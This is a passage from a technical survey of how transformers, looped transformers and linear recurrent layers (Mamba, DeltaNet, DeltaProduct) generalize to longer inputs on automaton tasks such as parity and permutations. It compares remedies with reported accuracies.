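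A model can also write only some of the states. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* trained models on scratchpads with randomly missing states. Probes found the next three states inside the network before it had written any of them, each in later layers than the one before. If such a model wrote only every third state, it would need a third as many passes, but its layers would have to compute the steps in between.

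Looped layers can take more steps without writing anything. But people can read and check written states, and *PAR* (2026) acknowledges that hidden steps are less transparent than a chain of thought.

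## Can changes to the architecture restore robustness without written states?

A scratchpad with a recency bias makes a transformer robust, but the model needs one pass per symbol and training data that contains the correct states. Researchers have also tried to achieve this robustness by changing the architecture. Some changed only the position encodings, others applied the same layers repeatedly, and others replaced attention with layers that carry a state from symbol to symbol.

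### Different position codes

Liu and colleagues randomly shifted position numbers so that training would cover the position codes that longer test inputs need. For each training batch, they drew a whole number between 0 and 400 and added it to every position number. Accuracy on longer inputs rose considerably for both nested brackets and parity, but did not reach 100%.

Shifting fixes only the unfamiliar position codes. Longer inputs still produce counts not seen in training and require longer lookups. These could explain the remaining errors, although Liu and colleagues did not trace the causes.

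Removing the position codes also helped on both tasks. This makes sense for parity, where the order of the symbols doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues found the result for brackets harder to understand. A possible explanation is that the C-RASP program for brackets uses only counts and needs no position numbers. A transformer without these codes also still has some information about position, since position $t$ can attend to only $t$ symbols.

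The position codes that work best at the training length may not work best on longer inputs. Liu and colleagues compared the usual sine-wave codes with a linear code, which grows in proportion to the position, at the training length and at twice that length. On the nine-cell gridworld, the two were about equal at the training length, but the sine-wave codes did much worse at double length. On the "abab" task, the sine-wave codes did better at the training length, but much of that advantage disappeared at double length.

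None of these changes gives the network a state to update. In the 2026 benchmark of variable assignments, rotary position encodings helped a transformer handle longer sequences when assignments overwrote a variable's value, but not when they added to it.

### Applying the same layers more often

A looped transformer can make more passes through its block of layers when the input is longer. If $E(x)$ stands for the vectors of the input symbols and $F$ for the block, the vectors after pass $k$ are

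$$H_k = F(H_{k-1} + E(x)), \qquad H_0 = 0, \quad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Every pass processes all positions and adds the original input again so that later passes can still use it. The design addresses two causes of failure. A fixed number of layers limits how many steps a network can compute, and when every layer has different weights, nothing makes the network reuse on long inputs what it learned on short ones.

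Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, start from programs in RASP-L, a restricted language similar in purpose to C-RASP. Nobody knows a RASP-L program for parity, but a single step of a parity algorithm is easy to write in it. Each pass shifts the input one place to the right, so that another bit arrives at the answer position, and flips the answer if that bit is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the bits arrive in reverse order:

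| Pass | Arriving bit | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Fan and colleagues trained the network without these intermediate answers, giving it only the final answer and the number of passes, which equals the number of bits. The same layers must produce the right answer after seven passes for a seven-bit input and after eight passes for an eight-bit input. A computation that advances by one bit per pass does this at every length.

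After training on up to 20 bits, the looped network was nearly perfect on more than 40. A transformer with 20 times as many layers, each with its own weights, did not extrapolate as well. Neither did a network that reused its layers but always made 20 passes, so sharing weights was not enough. The number of passes also had to match the input.

The network also has to stop at the right pass. If the number of passes is not given, it can run for a fixed maximum and keep the answer from the pass where its confidence was highest. This worked well when Fan and colleagues pooled many test sequences of the same length. For single sequences, it was less reliable on tasks where the answer does not settle after enough passes. They report that the answer settles on four tasks, and parity is not one of them. Choosing when to stop matters little for an automaton, because the number of symbols determines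 the number of passes.

### Looped transformers on five objects

Parity is an easy test because order doesn't matter. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung et al., 2026) uses a harder one. Five people each hold a ball of a different colour, and the network has to identify who holds which ball after a list of swaps. The training examples had 2 to 10 swaps and were labelled only with the final state. The network made as many passes as there were swaps.

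The experiments varied how the input describes a swap and whether the networks have sine-wave position codes. In one input format, a swap is a single token, such as "swap 0 and 3". In the other, it is a short sentence of several tokens. The table shows how often a network got all five balls right, averaged over three runs. The looped networks have one layer, and the seven-layer network does about the same amount of computation as they do on the training lengths.

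| Network | Swap format | Position codes | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped | one token | none | 100% | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Looped | one token | sine waves | 100% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Looped | sentence | none | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Looped | sentence | sine waves | 100% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Seven layers, no loop | one token | none | 100% | 28.1% | 0.0% |

Looping helps only in the first of these formats. A network that reads sentences has to work out which two names belong to the same swap. Without position codes it never learned to do this, and with them it learned a method that failed as soon as the list was longer than in training. This limits the result, because text normally uses several tokens to describe an event.

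Jung and colleagues also tried repeating position codes, giving the $t$-th swap code number $(t-1) \bmod P$ so that long lists contain no new codes. In the one-layer network, this was slightly worse than using no codes. In a six-layer looped network, accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps was 19.3% without codes, 27.3% with $P=2$ and 2.9% with $P=5$. The advantage of $P=2$ is uncertain because its runs ranged from 23.0% to 35.2%, while the three runs without codes ranged from 10.8% to 29.4%.

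A larger shared block helped more. With four layers in the block and twice the width, the looped network was correct on 99.4% of the lists with 11 to 19 swaps and 35.1% of those with 20 to 40. A 12-layer network of the same width without a loop reached 38.1% and 0.0%.

Extra passes at test time brought a further, limited gain. Jung and colleagues took one trained network with a two-layer block and multiplied the number of passes by a factor $\alpha$, so a list of $N$ swaps got $\lceil \alpha N \rceil$ passes:

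| Factor $\alpha$ | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.25 | 98.9% | 29.4% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 | 98.8% | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 24.4% | 0.0% |

If the network made exactly one swap per pass and was then finished, additional passes could not help. Jung and colleagues suggest that it gradually refines its answer instead, but the result comes from a single run.

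On 40 to 80 swaps, no looped network got more than one of the 500 test lists right (0.2%). The share of individual balls placed correctly was close to the 20% expected from guessing.

The learned step itself must stop working on longer lists, because accumulated errors cannot explain this collapse. The one-layer network got 90.6% of lists with about 15 swaps right, which implies an accuracy of about 99.3% per swap. At that rate it would still get about 82% of lists with 30 swaps right, but it got only 4.6% right on lists with 20 to 40 swaps. A plausible reason is that attention has to pick the right swap from a longer list than any in training, but Jung and colleagues do not identify the cause.

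*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) gives some evidence that looped transformers can learn a reusable step. Its three-layer looped networks were trained to follow chains of links in a knowledge graph, on inputs of length 12 or less. In one of the two designs, attention moved along the input from pass to pass and continued beyond position 12. On inputs of length 20, when the researchers replaced the state on which the 14th link depends, accuracy on that link fell to 9.4%. The network was therefore using the state from the previous step at a point it never reached in training.

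*PAR* proposes a measure of how far a network generalizes beyond its training length. It takes the shortest test length at which accuracy falls below the midpoint between guessing and 100%, and divides it by the training length. When each ball is scored separately, the midpoint is 60%. Jung and colleagues' one-layer network placed 97.5% of the balls correctly at 11 to 19 swaps and 36.1% at 20 to 40, so its factor is probably between two and three. Fan and colleagues' parity network reached a factor of at least two.

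The networks in both experiments made one pass per symbol or swap, so their depth grows in proportion to the input length and they are not shortcuts. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for a looped transformer needs only about $\log_2 n$ passes, but neither experiment tested whether training finds such a solution when the number of passes grows this slowly.

### A state that can be updated in parallel

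An LSTM carries a state, but it has to process the symbols one after another. Linear recurrent layers also carry a state and avoid most of this cost. Their update has the form

$$H_t = A(x_t)\,H_{t-1} + B(x_t).$$

The matrix $A(x_t)$ and the offset $B(x_t)$ can depend on the symbol in any way, but the old state enters only through a multiplication. Two updates in a row therefore combine into one of the same form:

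$$A_2(A_1 H + B_1) + B_2 = (A_2 A_1)\,H + (A_2 B_1 + B_2).$$

Combining these updates is function composition again, with a matrix and an offset in place of a list of states. The result stays the same size however many updates it combines, so parallel hardware can compute all the states with the doubling scheme in a number of rounds proportional to $\log T$. The weights don't depend on the input length, and the layer never has to find an earlier position by attention.

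Whether such a layer can hold an automaton's state depends on which matrices $A$ it allows.

### Parity needs a factor of −1

The layer can track parity with a single number, which starts at 1. It multiplies the number by −1 at each 1 in the input and leaves it unchanged at each 0. The input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 gives −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, where −1 means an odd number of 1s so far. The number is always 1 or −1, so a long input cannot produce an unfamiliar value.

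A layer can also count the 1s, but *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) points out that the count keeps growing and its remainder is hard to learn. Counting causes the same problem in transformers.

Mamba, a widely used layer of this type, and the original DeltaNet allow only factors between 0 and 1. If the input consists only of 1s, the factor is 0.5 and the offset is 1, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. The state can approach a fixed value or, with a factor of 1, keep growing, but it cannot alternate. Once rounding makes consecutive states identical, the output stays the same while the true parity keeps changing.

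Grazzi and colleagues prove that, with finite precision and a fixed number of layers, a linear recurrent network can track parity at every length only if some matrix $A(x)$ has an eigenvalue that is negative or not real. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales certain vectors. They made a small change to the two layers that extends the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without extra computation. Because no eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value, the state still cannot blow up.

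The models trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and were tested on sequences of 40 to 256. Accuracy is scaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. In the best of three runs, the change raised Mamba's score on parity from 0.000 to 1.000 and DeltaNet's from 0.017 to 1.000. A transformer scored 0.022.

One limit of the theorem is that its proof uses inputs that repeat one symbol. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that a layer with only non-negative eigenvalues can recognise repetitions of "abab" even with exact arithmetic, though it does so with matrices that the DeltaNet family cannot produce. Rounding may also get around the theorem, as in the benchmark's gated DeltaNet.

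The factor also has to depend on the symbol. A layer that always multiplies by −1 flips the sign of its state at every position, including those with a 0, so it tracks whether the position is even. On an input of only 1s this equals the parity, so Grazzi and colleagues' argument does not rule out combining such a layer with an ordinary Mamba layer. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) argues that the combination still cannot compute parity, because a single layer needs both a negative factor and dependence on the symbol.

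### Permutations need matrices that mix

Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each entry of the state is multiplied by its own factor and the entries never exchange values. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, which makes them poorly suited to tasks where order matters. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and an older layer, S4, can compute only what fixed-depth circuits for counting and comparing can compute. If a standard conjecture holds, neither can compose sequences of permutations of five objects at every length with a fixed number of layers. Allowing negative factors doesn't remove this obstacle by itself. In Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, Mamba did poorly on permutations of five objects with or without negative factors.

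DeltaNet updates its state like the benchmark's Gated DeltaNet but without the gate, so its matrix is $A = I - \beta\, k k^\top$, where $k$ has length 1. Take a state with three entries and $k = (1/\sqrt{2}, -1/\sqrt{2}, 0)$. With $\beta = 2$ and with $\beta = 1$, the matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

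The first matrix swaps the first two entries, which is a reflection. The second replaces both entries with their average, which loses the information about which was which. The original DeltaNet allows $\beta$ only up to 1, so it can get no closer to a swap than this averaging. The extended range allows $\beta = 2$, which produces the swap.

One reflection per symbol is enough if every symbol is a swap. A one-layer DeltaNet with the extended range, trained on sequences of 32 swaps, fully learned the five-object task. With the original range, even a five-layer model generalized only slightly beyond the training length. When the input could be any of the 120 permutations, every model failed before length 30.

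A permutation of $m$ objects can take up to $m-1$ swaps, so permuting five objects can take four reflections, one per swap. Grazzi and colleagues let the network apply that many by spreading each permutation over four tokens. A five-layer DeltaNet then extrapolated well up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations.

Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaProduct*, moved the extra reflections into the layer. It applies $n_h$ of them for each symbol:

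$$A(x_t) = \prod_{j=1}^{n_h} \left(I - \beta_{t,j}\, k_{t,j} k_{t,j}^\top\right).$$

One-layer networks trained on products of up to 128 permutations needed two reflections to extrapolate reliably to products of up to 512 for permutations of three objects, and four for permutations of five objects, as the theory predicts. They needed only two for the permutations of four objects (S4) and the even permutations of five (A5), although the general theorem suggests three and four, respectively.

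The saving is possible because S4 has the same structure as the rotations of a cube, A5 has the same structure as the rotations of an icosahedron, and two reflections in a row make one rotation. The trained S4 network seems to use this geometry. In one of its heads, both values of $\beta$ were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and the vectors $k$ lay almost entirely in three dimensions.

Stacking more layers with one reflection each helped less. Five such layers failed to learn S4, and two did poorly on permutations of three objects, even though Siems and colleagues prove that two layers are enough.

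### Why an exact solution can still drift

A layer that can represent the right rotations may still learn them slightly wrong. Suppose a counter modulo 5 represents its state as an angle, and adding 1 should turn it by 72 degrees. If the learned turn is 72.5 degrees, 40 additions produce an error of 20 degrees, which still leaves the angle closest to the right state. After 72 additions the error is 36 degrees, halfway to the next state, and beyond that the network starts giving wrong answers. If the training sequences are shorter than this, the error doesn't affect accuracy during training.

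*Symmetry in Time* (2026) corrects this drift by rounding each learned turn to the nearest exact fraction of a full circle. Before rounding, the trained networks scored 49% and 17% on lengths 40 to 256, close to chance. The paper concludes that the networks had learned the group and that the inexact angles had caused the low scores.

For A5 and S5, the network's layers use quaternions, which describe rotations in three dimensions, and S5 gets an extra layer for whether the permutation is even or odd. Training sequences had 3 to 40 symbols and a label only at the end. For each group task, the best run made no errors on lengths 256 to 1,000, up to 25 times the training length. The researchers chose which version of each network to keep by its accuracy on lengths 40 to 256, so the result depends on having some examples longer than the training sequences.

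The offset $B$ can also hurt generalization to longer sequences. Permutation tasks don't need it, because multiplying the state by the right matrix is enough. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) compares layers built from reflections with and without the offset, at the same width and with the same data. Networks with the offset fitted sequences of length 32 but collapsed on longer ones, while networks without it stayed exact up to length 512, even on S5.

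In another test, training started from an exact solution with the offset at zero, but it increased the offset and destroyed the network's performance on longer inputs. Setting the offset back to zero after training, with no other changes, restored exact results in 18 of 20 runs across parity, S4, A5 and S5. These networks had minimal width, and the correct automaton was evidently present in them throughout training.

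Removing the offset is not a general remedy. Grazzi and colleagues' construction for arbitrary automata uses the offset for "write" symbols, where the matrix erases the old state and the offset supplies the new one. DeltaProduct also has an offset and still extrapolated on S5 from 128 to 512 symbols, so whether the offset does harm may depend on the training length and other details of the set-up.

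### What the remedies repair and what they cost

These layers can also be used in ordinary language models. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNets with up to 1.3 billion parameters on general text. The extended range kept training stable and improved predictions on code and mathematics, and overall quality stayed comparable. But success on permutations may not carry over to such material. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that, unlike the group tasks, running code gives a learner few labels and often involves randomness.

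The table compares the remedies. A linear recurrent layer needs one update per symbol when it reads an input in order, but about $\log T$ rounds when parallel hardware processes the whole input at once. The total work grows in proportion to $n_h$, the number of reflections per symbol. Reaches are given as multiples of the longest training length. They come from different tasks and selection rules, so small differences between them mean little.

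| Remedy | What it repairs | Reach | Sequential steps for $T$ symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted or missing position codes (Liu and colleagues) | Unfamiliar position codes | Parity and brackets: better at up to 3 times, not perfect | Fixed number of layers |
| Scratchpad with recency bias (Liu and colleagues) | Dependence on counts and distant symbols | Parity and brackets: perfect at 3 times | $T$ passes |
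| Looped transformer, parity (Fan and colleagues) | Fixed depth, separate solutions for each length | Nearly perfect at 2 times | $T$ passes |
| Looped transformer, five objects (Jung and colleagues) | The same | Up to 99% at 2 times, up to 35% at 2 to 4 times, chance at 4 to 8 times | $T$ passes |
| Factors down to −1 (Grazzi and colleagues) | A state that cannot alternate | Parity: perfect at 6 times | About $\log T$ rounds per layer |
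| Several reflections per symbol (Siems and colleagues) | A state that cannot follow general permutations | S5: reliable at 4 times | About $\log T$ rounds, with $n_h$ times the work |
| Layers built from exact rotations (*Symmetry in Time*) | Drift | A5 and S5: best runs exact at 25 times | About $\log T$ rounds per layer |
| Reflections without an offset (*The Automaton Underneath*) | An additive term that spoils long inputs | S5: exact at 16 times | About $\log T$ rounds per layer |
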